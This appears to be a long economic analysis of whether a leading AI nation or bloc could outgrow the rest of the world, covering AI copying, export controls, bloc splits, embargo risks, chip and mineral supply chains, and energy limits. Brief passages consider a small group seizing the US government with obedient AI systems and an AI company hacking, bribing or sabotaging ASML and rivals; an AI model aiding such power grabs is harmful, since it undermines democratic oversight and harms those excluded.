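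The same model can look close to the frontier on one test and far behind on another. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind them on offensive cyber tasks when AISI and CAISI tested it together.

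If the efficiency of AI software triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a lag of four to seven months implies a c of roughly 120% to 250% a year in the copying equation. This overstates copying, because followers also invent, but it suggests that AI software spreads far faster than the 5% in the first row of the table.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how followers copy leading AI systems. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals built their own within months. Followers also train their models on the answers of better ones, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. The essay's guess is that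 distillation lets a company match the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

The leader could close some of these routes by not releasing its best models. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap may already be wider than tests of public models show.

This evidence doesn't show how fast a country could copy a factory. A company can download an open-weight model, but a chip plant needs specialised machines, suppliers and workers who know how to run it. Even Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, on which open models trail by about seven months, measures reasoning about photographs, not a robot's ability to assemble furniture.

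### What late adoption costs poorer countries

Physical technologies have spread much more slowly. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. New technologies now arrive sooner than they used to, but the gap in how much countries use them has widened.

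A model from Coefficient Giving uses this evidence to estimate the cost of adopting AI late. In the model, machines take over a rising share of tasks in rich countries and China over 15 years, until growth there reaches about 18% a year. Other countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Each year taken off the delay is worth about $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of the world's annual output.

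The delay comes partly from wages. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to run, it saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. In the model, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour waits about ten years if machine costs halve every three years. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and have less reliable electricity, so free access to the best AI would not remove the delay.

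The assumption of a fixed delay may be too optimistic about poor countries. Many of them never fully adopted earlier technologies, yet in the model every country eventually reaches full automation. The model also leaves out trade, which could raise demand for minerals and other exports from poorer countries.

These losses are large, but they would do little to give one nation most of the world's output. The model covers 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200, who produce roughly 18% of world output. If their output fell to a fifth of what it would otherwise have been and nothing else changed, a country with 25% of world output would have about 29%. To reach half of world output, the United States would also have to outgrow Europe, Japan and China, where high wages or existing robot factories make adoption much easier.

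### Why companies would sell anyway

Suppose the United States produces 100 and the rest of the world 300. An American company sells robot-making machinery abroad, which adds 2 to American output. Foreign industry learns enough from the machinery to add 10 to its own. The United States is richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 25% to 24.8%. The company has no reason to care about the country's share, and if it turns the sale down, a competitor can take it.

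AI companies would find such sales especially hard to refuse because they would need foreign factories and workers to turn their systems' ideas into goods. If German workers build the robots, the technology is in Germany from the start, and keeping it secret from them would be far harder than guarding a laboratory in California.

The US government could ban the sale of AI services abroad, but Davidson expects that this would cost American companies a lot of revenue and send customers to Chinese ones. Cheaper Chinese models are already available. AISI estimates that one long cyber test cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

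Davidson also wonders whether American companies could tell their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy American technology. That might work if one company had a monopoly, but if several were competing, the one whose AI helped with everything would have the better product.

Secrecy at home would also be difficult. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with, and Davidson believes that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A rival can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart. Many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, Americans included, to gain a larger share of world output.

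### Export controls and who might extend them

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China by restricting sales to it of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has repeatedly changed the rules. In August 2025, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in the sales it regulates.

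According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the controls and China's weaker chip industry both hamper Chinese AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and the essay weakly guesses that the overall gap in computing power has not changed much. It expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years. After that, the gap will depend largely on the controls and on how quickly China learns to make better chips.

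Chip controls limit how much AI a rival can train and run, but they don't stop ideas from reaching it. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. But the controls could matter more if AI takes over AI research, because the company with the most chips could then run the most automated researchers.

To outgrow a rival, a leader would probably have to restrict access to advanced AI as well as to chips. The Forethought essay describes two ways this might happen. Davidson thinks the more likely one is that an American-led bloc extends the current controls, but a Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI. This would be easier for a bloc than for a single country, because a bloc could shut out its rivals and still use its members' industry. The American bloc, for instance, could keep using German and Japanese factories. But every member would have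 to enforce the rules, and each would have companies that wanted to sell to the rivals.

The other possibility is that a small group seizes the American government in a coup and uses obedient AI systems to run the state and much of the economy. The group could then block any sale it wanted to. It would face neither competing companies nor voters, and might want to dominate other countries as an end in itself. Most Americans would therefore have strong reasons to resist the conditions that make copying easiest to prevent.

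### Whether a winning bloc would split

A bloc that outgrew everyone else could later split in the same way. In Davidson's example of 100 equal parties, 51 exclude the rest, and 26 of those then exclude the other 25. This could continue, with 14 excluding 12, then 8 excluding 6, and so on until two are left. If chance decides who stays, each of the original 51 has about a 4% chance of being one of the last two.

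Parties that foresaw this could still form some blocs. Suppose that no party will join a group that is bound to expel some of its members later. Two equal parties are safe together because neither has a majority, but in a group of three, any two can expel the third. Four are safe because any three who might expel the fourth know that one of them would be expelled next. By the same reasoning, the next safe sizes are 8, 16, 32 and 64. Of 100 parties, 64 could therefore exclude the other 36 without splitting later, while a bloc of 51 would go on to expel some of its own members.

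A real bloc is harder to hold together because its members are unequal. On Davidson's figures, the United States and Australia alone would have a majority within the allied bloc, and could in principle outgrow the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada. Those allies would have good reason to ask for guarantees before giving up their trade with China.

Davidson notes that people stage coups even though each one sets a precedent for the next, so the risk of setting a precedent may not deter a bloc. He finds two other replies more convincing: democracies that united against autocracies might have less reason to turn on one another, and if a single country wins, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

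A commenter on the essay doubted that a government could always do this. A government can restrain its richest citizens partly because it has the support of a population whose work and taxes matter. If a small elite owned the AI systems and robots that produced nearly everything, it might no longer need the rest of the country, and the government might lack the power to make the elite act in the national interest. The elite could then exclude most other citizens, or form a new bloc with AI owners abroad.

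## Self-sufficiency and the risk of embargo

A leader that shut out its rivals could no longer buy what they sell. Davidson accepts that no country makes every kind of good that growth requires, but he thinks a leader could withstand the loss of trade. He illustrates this with a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level.

### Why one kind of output hides the problem

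The growth equations assume a single good that a country can consume, sell or turn into any machine. In such a model, losing an import worth 1% of output reduces output by about 1%. In a real economy, the loss depends on how well other goods can replace the missing one.

Suppose an input makes up 1% of the value of production and an embargo cuts its supply by 90%. The table shows how far total output falls for different elasticities of substitution (σ) between that input and all other inputs.

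| σ | Fall in total output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 90% |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives roughly Davidson's threefold fall. If the embargo removed the input completely, output would drop to zero at any elasticity of 1 or below. Elasticities usually rise with time, because engineers can redesign a product in a few years but not in a few weeks.

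Countries often don't know what they depend on. In 2026, conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur. Sulphur is the raw material for sulphuric acid, which refiners use to process copper, lithium and rare earths. China restricted its acid exports in May. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), acid became so expensive that it overtook energy as the largest cost for some producers.

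### Who makes an advanced chip

Advanced chips are the standard example of a product that no country can make alone. The table lists the main steps in making them and the firms that dominate each step.

| Step | Dominant firms | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Japan |
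| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf | Netherlands, Germany |
| Etching, depositing and inspecting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

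The three design-software companies have about three-quarters of their market, and the two Japanese wafer makers have about half of the wafer market. TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced processors. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and Zeiss is its only mirror supplier.

The United States is strong in chip design and factory equipment, but to make the best chips by itself, it would have to replace Dutch, German, Japanese, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. An American-led bloc would already include nearly all of these suppliers. China doesn't lead in any step of making these chips, so it would have the most to build for itself.

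### Rare earths, gallium and graphite

China's strength is in minerals, more in refining than in mining them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, including those in robots. China mined 270,000 metric tons in 2025, compared with 51,000 in the United States and 29,000 in Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The Deep Dive (2026), reporting US Geological Survey data, puts China's share of world production at 69%. China refines an even larger share, over 90% according to the IEA, so ore mined elsewhere often goes there before it can be used.

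The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, a third of what it used, and 71% of its rare earth imports came from China, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* points out that trade data also miss part of the dependence, because they count magnets shipped separately but not those inside finished goods.

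Gallium, which manufacturers use in chips for radar, telecommunications and high-performance computers, is an even more extreme case. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and that the United States has produced none since 1987. Yet American gallium imports were worth only about $15 million in 2025.

Graphite goes into the negative electrodes of batteries. China produces 79% of the world's natural graphite and refines over 90% of all graphite. Outside China, only a few companies make the equipment for processing it to battery grade. The IEA estimates that a complete halt in battery-grade graphite trade would put at risk over $300 billion a year of production outside China.

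According to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*, the United States imports its entire supply of 16 minerals, including gallium, natural graphite and yttrium.

### Restrictions in both directions

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Washington tightened its rules on chip technology. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare earths. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. China replied in October with wider controls, which would have covered goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese rare earths.

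The two governments then agreed a truce. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending rare earth restrictions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Both suspensions now run until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony stays suspended until 27 January, though exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military. The truce did not cover the April 2025 controls, which stayed in force.

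The United States added restrictions in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to AI chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to use such chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a licence. The rule could matter a good deal, since the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

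The Chinese controls had quick effects. After April 2025, some carmakers slowed or temporarily stopped production. China exported 17 tons of yttrium to the United States in the eight months after the controls began, down from 333 tons in the eight months before. Aircraft-engine makers, who use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, reported shortages and rationing. In Europe, gallium and two of the heavy rare earths came to cost about five times as much as in China.

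The gallium ban worked less well. Schnebele estimates that American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, at a price about 30% higher. Countries other than China produced only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium that year, so most of the imports must have been recycled metal, old stocks or Chinese gallium. China did not lift the ban until November, so much of any Chinese gallium probably passed through other countries. An embargo by one country is less effective if its other customers can resell what they buy.

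### How long recovery takes

An economy that has fallen to a third of its former output must double about 1.6 times to recover (2^1.585 = 3). The middle column of the table shows how long this takes if the economy immediately returns to its old growth rate. The last column assumes a feedback strength of 1, so an economy a third as large grows at a third of the rate.

| Growth before the break | Recovery at the old growth rate | Recovery if growth depends on size |
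|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 37 years | 67 years |
| Doubling every two years | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Doubling every year | 19 months | 35 months |
| Doubling every month | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |

This is why Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss. No modern government would give up 37 years of growth, but one whose economy doubled every month might well give up seven weeks. Recovery takes longer if growth accelerates with size, as his main argument requires, but with a feedback strength of 0.25 it takes only about 15% longer than in the middle column.

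Recovery here means returning to the old level of output. In the same time, a country that lost nothing and kept growing at the old rate would have tripled its output.

### Shared losses and one-sided ones

Davidson's example assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their output. If the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units and all output falls to a third, the leader produces 20 and the rest of the world 13.3, so the leader's share is still 60%.

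If only the leader depends on trade with the others, an embargo cuts its output from 60 to 20 while theirs stays at 40. Its share drops to 33%, and with accelerating growth the others would then outgrow it. A 60% leader loses its majority if it alone loses more than a third of its output. For a leader with 51%, a loss of 4% is enough. A leader would have to start with at least 75% to still match the rest of the world after its output alone fell by two-thirds.

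The value of trade is a poor guide to which side an embargo would hurt more, because a country can choose what to withhold. If each side sold the other 10 units a year, those sales would equal 17% of the leader's output and 25% of everyone else's, which suggests that the smaller side would lose more. But China hurt American manufacturers by withholding a few hundred tons of yttrium, without having to stop selling clothes and toys.

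Other countries could also keep trading among themselves. If they stopped trading with the United States, Dutch lithography machines would still reach Taiwan, and Chinese magnets would still reach Germany. These countries would mainly lose American AI systems, chip designs and factory equipment. How much that hurt them would depend on how good their own AI was by then.

### When machines cannot build machines

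Recovery is quick in Davidson's calculation because growth resumes soon after the break. In the earlier model of machines that build machines, an economy grows by 25% a year if each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, 30% of output goes into new machines and 5% of the machines wear out each year. If losing trade cuts the output of each machine to a third and nothing replaces the missing imports, growth falls to 5%. The same loss would make an economy that had been growing by 5% a year shrink by 1.7% a year.

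The leader recovers quickly from an embargo only if it soon learns to make what it used to import. If the missing good is essential for building new machines, the economy can't add to its capital until then. Existing machines might still run well for years, and output might hardly fall at first. But if the rest of the world doubled its output every year, a leader that stopped growing at 60% of world output would lose its majority in about seven months and have 27% after two years.

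ASML's machines are this kind of good. If ASML stopped selling them, existing chip factories could keep making chips, as long as someone supplied spare parts and repairs. Their capacity would stay roughly the same, so the world's stock of chips would grow by a similar number each year instead of doubling repeatedly.

Stockpiles help less when growth is fast. A mineral stockpile that would last five years at today's rate of use lasts just over two years if use doubles every year, and about five months if it doubles every month. Even so, stockpiling is cheap. The IEA puts the net annual cost for 11 high-risk materials at under $900 million for all countries other than the dominant supplier.

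### What ending trade has cost before

Measured losses from ending trade are far smaller than Davidson's threefold fall. From December 1807 to March 1809, President Jefferson's government banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. The economic historian Douglas Irwin estimated in 2005 that the ban cost about 5% of national income, when exports and shipping earnings made up about 13%. Some trade continued, and American producers began making goods that the country had imported.

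Japan underwent the opposite change in 1859, when it opened its ports after having almost no foreign trade. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown used prices from before and after the opening to calculate that trade would have made Japan richer in the early 1850s by at most 8 or 9% of GDP.

Both economies were mostly agricultural, and neither needed foreign parts to build its tools. But modern estimates for the United States are similar. Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare concluded in 2018 that Americans gain 2 to 8% of GDP from trade.

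A simple version of the model behind such estimates shows why they are low. Americans spend about 92 cents of every dollar on American goods. In the model, income without trade, as a fraction of income with trade, equals this home share raised to the power 1/(σ − 1), where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign goods. With Acemoglu and Ventura's σ of 2.6, the United States would lose about 5% of its income. A two-thirds loss would require a σ of about 1.08.

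Ralph Ossa showed in 2015 that estimated gains from trade are much larger when elasticities are allowed to differ between industries instead of being averaged, because a few imports are critical even though most are easy to replace. Such estimates also assume the economy has had time to adjust, so they leave out the first months of an embargo, when factories stand idle because they lack a part.

Rare earths give some idea of how large the short-run loss might be. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is about 6% of all output outside China at market exchange rates. This figure probably overstates the loss to GDP, because the value of a car includes parts that other firms made, and not all production at risk would stop.

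An economy growing at 3% a year would recover from an 8% loss in less than three years, and one that doubled every year would recover in about six weeks. Davidson's figure therefore looks much too high for an economy like today's, but it could be too low for a highly automated one, where chips and electric motors would go into almost everything that produces further growth.

### Could ASML hold out?

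Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed this problem by imagining that the first company to reach superintelligent AI needs ASML's help to make better lithography machines. Davidson argued that ASML could instead wait for the second-place AI company and help it partly catch up.

Kokotajlo thinks ASML would not be able to hold out against the AI company. The AI company could hack ASML to steal its designs, buy it in a hostile takeover, or bribe its employees and board members. It could also pay ASML's suppliers enough to switch to supplying the AI company, and then build its own machines in less than six months. He considers ASML close to the hardest case, because makers of robots and raw materials face more competition and would find it harder to jointly refuse to sell.

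Davidson agrees that ASML is one of the hardest cases but doubts that these methods would work quickly. Companies like ASML already expect hackers, so they keep important data on computers with no internet connection, and much of their knowledge is in engineers' heads. ASML's factories also took many years of its suppliers' output to build, so even a far more efficient newcomer would need months to match that capacity. But he concedes that an exceptionally persuasive AI system could weaken ASML's position. He thinks Kokotajlo's best argument is that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI projects for years, since ASML would then have nobody else to wait for.

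Davidson's question assumes that the leader respects international norms, which rules out hacking, bribery and sabotage. Using only lawful methods, the leader would have to pay ASML's price, buy the company with the Dutch government's consent or develop a replacement. The outcome depends on whether a rival AI developer catches up before the replacement is ready. If a replacement took two years, ASML could bargain hard if the rival were six months behind, but not if it were three years behind.

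The leader's nationality also matters. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the American government could respond to an embargo by threatening to cut off ASML's supply of them. China has no comparable leverage over the company.

### Leaving gradually

Davidson finds gradual decoupling more plausible than a sudden break. The leader would replace its foreign suppliers one by one, so its output would grow more slowly for a time but never fall. Suppose its economy would otherwise double every year, and decoupling cuts output to a third of what it would have been, with the loss spread evenly over five years. Output then doubles about every 18 months, and after five years it is 11 times its starting level instead of 32 times.

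Gradual decoupling helps the leader mainly by giving it time to learn to make the missing goods before it needs them, which reduces the loss. Spreading the same loss over five years would not by itself protect the leader's share. If the others kept doubling every year, a leader with a 60% share would still end up with 33%.

Decoupling has been slow so far. Japan began investing in foreign rare earth projects in 2011, the year after China imposed restrictions. It put $250 million into the Australian company Lynas, which in May 2025 became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, used in heat-resistant magnets. China was still able to use rare earth restrictions against Japan in 2026.

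The United States has moved faster since the 2025 controls, and CSIS counts over $7.3 billion in government commitments to rare earth supply. These include a guaranteed minimum price for the output of MP Materials, which runs the main American mine. But CSIS expects a complete supply chain outside China to take years. According to the IEA, existing and announced projects outside the leading producer would provide nearly 50,000 tons of mined rare earths by 2035, but magnet factories for only about 18,000 tons. Building a refinery outside the dominant supplier costs from 20% to over 150% more, and running it costs about 50% more.

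Diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost little relative to the size of a large economy. The IEA estimates that it would take about $60 billion over ten years, and even a tripling of rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Getting equipment, permits and skilled workers causes longer delays than raising the money. AI could shorten the time needed to design a refinery or train its operators, but someone would still have to build the plant and get it working reliably.

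Gradual decoupling also gives other countries warning. If they expect the leader to stop trading once it no longer needs them, they have a reason to impose an embargo early, while it still needs them.

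## Energy, land and mineral limits within one nation's borders

A country that can do without imports is still limited to the energy, land and ore within its borders. We can compare how many times those resources would allow its output to double with how many doublings it would need to produce most of the world's output. If no other economy grows, the United States needs about 1.6 doublings to go from a quarter of world output to half, and about eight to go from a quarter to 99%.

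### What a country's sunlight could power

Solar power gives the clearest territorial limit, because the supply depends on area. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) estimate that 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre arrive above the atmosphere. The average over the whole globe, day and night, is 340 watts. The planet reflects about 29% of this, and air and clouds absorb some of the rest, so a square metre of ground in a fairly sunny country gets roughly 200 watts. Today's panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, so a square metre of panel yields about 40 watts.

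The United States has about 9 million square kilometres of land. Solar panels covering all of it would yield about 360 terawatts (trillion watts). The country now uses about 3 terawatts of energy of all kinds, and the world uses about 23. American energy use could therefore double nearly seven times, or the world's nearly four times, before reaching 360 terawatts.

| Country | Land, million km² | Share of world land | Solar power at full cover | Energy use today | Doublings at full cover | Doublings at 10% cover |
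|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 | 7% | 360 TW | about 3 TW | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| China | 9.4 | 7% | 380 TW | about 5 TW | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Russia | 16.4 | 13% | 390 TW | about 1 TW | 8.6 | 5.3 |

(The shares leave out Antarctica. The table assumes 200 watts of sunlight for the United States and China, which is a little generous to both, and 120 for Russia.)

Russia has nearly twice as much land as the United States but would get hardly any more solar power from it, because so much of it is far north.

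Covering even a tenth of a country with solar panels would be a drastic change. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that built-up land covers only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million habitable square kilometres. The next table shows how much American land the leader would need to cover to reach different shares of world output, if other countries' output stayed the same and each unit of output took as much energy as it does now. The last column is for panels with an efficiency of 70%, roughly the physical limit for any solar device.

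| American share of world output | Rise in output | Power needed | Land covered, today's panels | Land covered, best possible panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 9 TW | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27-fold | 81 TW | 23% | 6% |
| 99% | 297-fold | 890 TW | 2.5 times the whole country | 71% |

The gaps between rows of solar panels might double these areas. But engines and power stations lose most of the energy in coal and oil as heat, so doing the same work with electricity takes less energy. The two corrections roughly cancel.

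Territory would therefore not stop the United States from producing half of the world's output, and probably not 90%, but it could well keep the country below 99%. Territory also rules out the slowest routes. With a feedback strength of 0.25, the leader in the earlier example had to grow 166,000-fold to reach 99 times its rival's output. For the United States, that much growth would require about 500,000 terawatts, four times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

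Erdil and Besiroglu, who ask a similar question about the whole world, find room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold. They judge it unlikely that such limits would prevent growth of 30% a year, a rate at which a hundredfold rise takes about 18 years. Their figure for current energy use, 40 terawatts, is nearly twice the usual one, so they may understate how much energy use could grow. But their estimates pool the world's sunlight and land, and a country that has cut itself off can use only its own part.

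### Nuclear power and the planet's heat

Fission needs about an eighth as much land as solar panels to generate the same power. A one-gigawatt reactor and its grounds take up about three square kilometres, which works out to about 330 watts per square metre. Fission requires uranium, which some countries lack. Fusion, if engineers can make it work cheaply, could run largely on lithium and on deuterium extracted from seawater. A country with either technology could generate well over 360 terawatts.

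All of the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. When a motor turns a wheel, for example, friction warms the wheel and the road. The Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. Reactors add heat that would not otherwise have been released, while solar panels on the ground add little because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.

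The physicist Tom Murphy has used this to argue that growth in energy use must end. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) reports that American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, and that continuing at that rate would make the planet unbearably hot within a few hundred years. In Murphy's later calculation the surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, though he told UC San Diego Today that this is not a prediction. His formula, with the temperature in kelvins and h as the heat that people add per square metre, is

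surface temperature = ((240 + h) ÷ 0.0000000567)^(1/4) + 33

The 240 is the sunlight the planet absorbs, and the 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases. Abbot and Malani replace the boiling point with a limit from detailed climate models, in which the oceans begin to evaporate in a runaway greenhouse effect once sunlight rises by somewhere between 10% and 21%. They treat added heat as equivalent to added sunlight. At 2.3% growth a year, we would reach the limit in about 300 years.

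| Heat from reactors or fuel | Warming by Murphy's formula | Doublings of American energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 23 TW (world use today) | 0.01 °C | 2.9 |
| 360 TW | 0.2 °C | 6.9 |
| 1,900 TW | 1 °C | 9.3 |
| 12,000 to 26,000 TW | runaway greenhouse | 12 to 13 |

Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The formula ignores this, so the true warming in the middle rows would probably be about three times as large. Nuclear power would therefore let the United States double its energy use only a few more times than covering the country with solar panels would, before the planet warmed seriously. Three hundred years is also too long a timescale for an automated economy. If its energy use doubled every year, it would go from 3 terawatts to about 12,000 in twelve years.

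Countries share the Earth's limited capacity to absorb waste heat, unlike sunlight, which each country collects on its own territory. A reactor in Texas warms its own surroundings most, but winds and ocean currents spread the heat, so enough reactors in one country would warm all the others too. The leading country could use most of this capacity before others had the technology to use any. If governments then agreed to freeze waste heat at current levels, they would preserve the leading country's share. Countries that bore the warming without getting the economic output would have good reason to refuse.

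### Growth without more energy

Output can still rise after energy use stops growing, if each unit of energy produces more. Abbot and Malani report that between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and energy use by 2.07%. Output per unit of energy therefore rose by 1.2% a year, though a table of commodities in the same paper implies 1.9%. If the 1.2% rate continued, income could grow at that rate with constant population and energy use.

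At 1.2% a year, output per unit of energy takes 58 years to double, which is very slow for a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world. Automated research could speed this up, but physical efficiency has limits. Perfecting solar panels would add less than two doublings, and eliminating all energy waste would add another 1.6 if about two-thirds of the energy people use is now wasted.

Murphy argues that these physical limits eventually cap the economy too. Abbot and Malani reply that he makes a category error, because GDP measures value. A pill that prevents dementia is worth far more than the same molecules in another arrangement, but takes hardly any more energy to make. A play that once entertained a single theatre audience can entertain millions on television.

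Their reply is right about what GDP counts, but it doesn't establish how fast that value can grow. In their projections, output keeps growing at its past rate, and energy use rises to supply any growth that technology does not. The date when the planet overheats then depends heavily on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| β | Years until the waste-heat limit |
|---|---|
| 2.5 (median across industries) | under 100 |
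| 1.1 | under 200 |
| 1.045 (matches past growth) | about 300 |
| 1.0 | over 1,000 |
| 0.9 | never |

The dates vary this much largely because energy has a weight of only about 2% in their production formula, so making up a 1% shortfall in output takes about 64% more energy. The formula also lets a country replace nearly all of its energy with other inputs. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that other economists have shown that such formulas violate the laws of thermodynamics.

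If a leading country relied on high-value services for growth, energy would become the scarce input, and its owners would receive a larger share of the world's income unless people were willing to keep spending more on services instead. Services would also do little to help the country build ships or factories.

### Which ores a country has

A mineral deposit is a place where geology has concentrated a metal far above its level in ordinary rock. Deposits are unevenly spread, and even very large countries lack some. The United States mines almost no manganese, chromium, tin or niobium. China has to import most of its oil, iron ore and copper ore. Russia has a wider range than either but buys most of its manganese abroad. (Gallium and rare earths are a different problem, since what other countries mostly lack there is refining.)

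Geology matters less for common metals. Ordinary rock is about 8% aluminium and 5% iron, so no large country could run out of either, although extracting them from poor material takes more energy. The same rock contains only about 0.006% copper and about four parts per billion of gold. Producing the world's yearly gold supply from ordinary rock would mean processing over 800 billion tons of it, which even at $20 a ton would cost about an eighth of world output.

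Miners move to poorer ores gradually. American copper ore contained more than 3% copper around 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners have to dig six times as much rock for each ton of metal. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations reports that copper cost less in 2011, after adjusting for inflation, than it did on average between 1900 and 1920, even though world production had grown tenfold. Better machinery made up for the poorer ore. However, these are world prices, and a country limited to its own deposits would reach the poor ones sooner.

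A nation could probably afford much higher mineral extraction costs. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, as Binder points out, so if every mineral cost ten times as much to extract, total costs would rise by about 9%. He expects cheap oil to run out first, once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

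A missing mineral does much less harm if something else can replace it, but switching takes time. Abbot and Malani tracked the use of 18 commodities from about 1960. Aluminium use grew by 4.6% a year and lead use by only 1%, while output per unit of land rose about eightfold. They take this as evidence that economies can shift away from whatever is scarce. But the use of all 18 commodities grew, including tin and lead, so the shift slowed the growth of demand without reducing demand itself. The shift also took decades, and an automated economy might need the same change within a few years.

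The faster an economy grows, the less of its metal can come from recycling. If machines last ten years, today's scrap comes from the machines built ten years ago. In an economy growing by 3% a year, that scrap could supply about three-quarters of the metal for new machines. In an economy that doubles every year, it supplies about 0.1%. Once growth stops, recycling could supply nearly all the metal needed, so a country short of ore has the most difficulty while it is trying to outgrow other countries.

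### Shares once technology stops improving

A country's share of world output depends mainly on its technology and capital as long as no country is close to its resource limits. The United States produces about 25% of world output on 7% of the land, and Russia about 2% on 13%. Once the leader has reached the limits of technology and other countries are catching up, how far they get depends on their resources.

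Suppose every country has the same technology, A, and produces

output = A × K^(1−θ) × N^θ

where K is its machines, N is its usable energy and land, and θ is the weight of those resources in production. Countries build machines until another one is no longer worth its cost. If that happens at the same return everywhere, each country ends up with the same output per machine. The formula then requires the same number of machines per unit of resources, and hence the same output per unit of resources. A country's share of world output equals its share of N.

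If each country's share of world output came to match its share of the world's land, the United States or China would fall from a hypothetical 90% of output to 7%, and Russia would fall from 90% to 13%. No country has enough land to keep a majority of output under that condition. Even Davidson's group of allies, which now produces 50.5% of world output, has only about 23% of the land.

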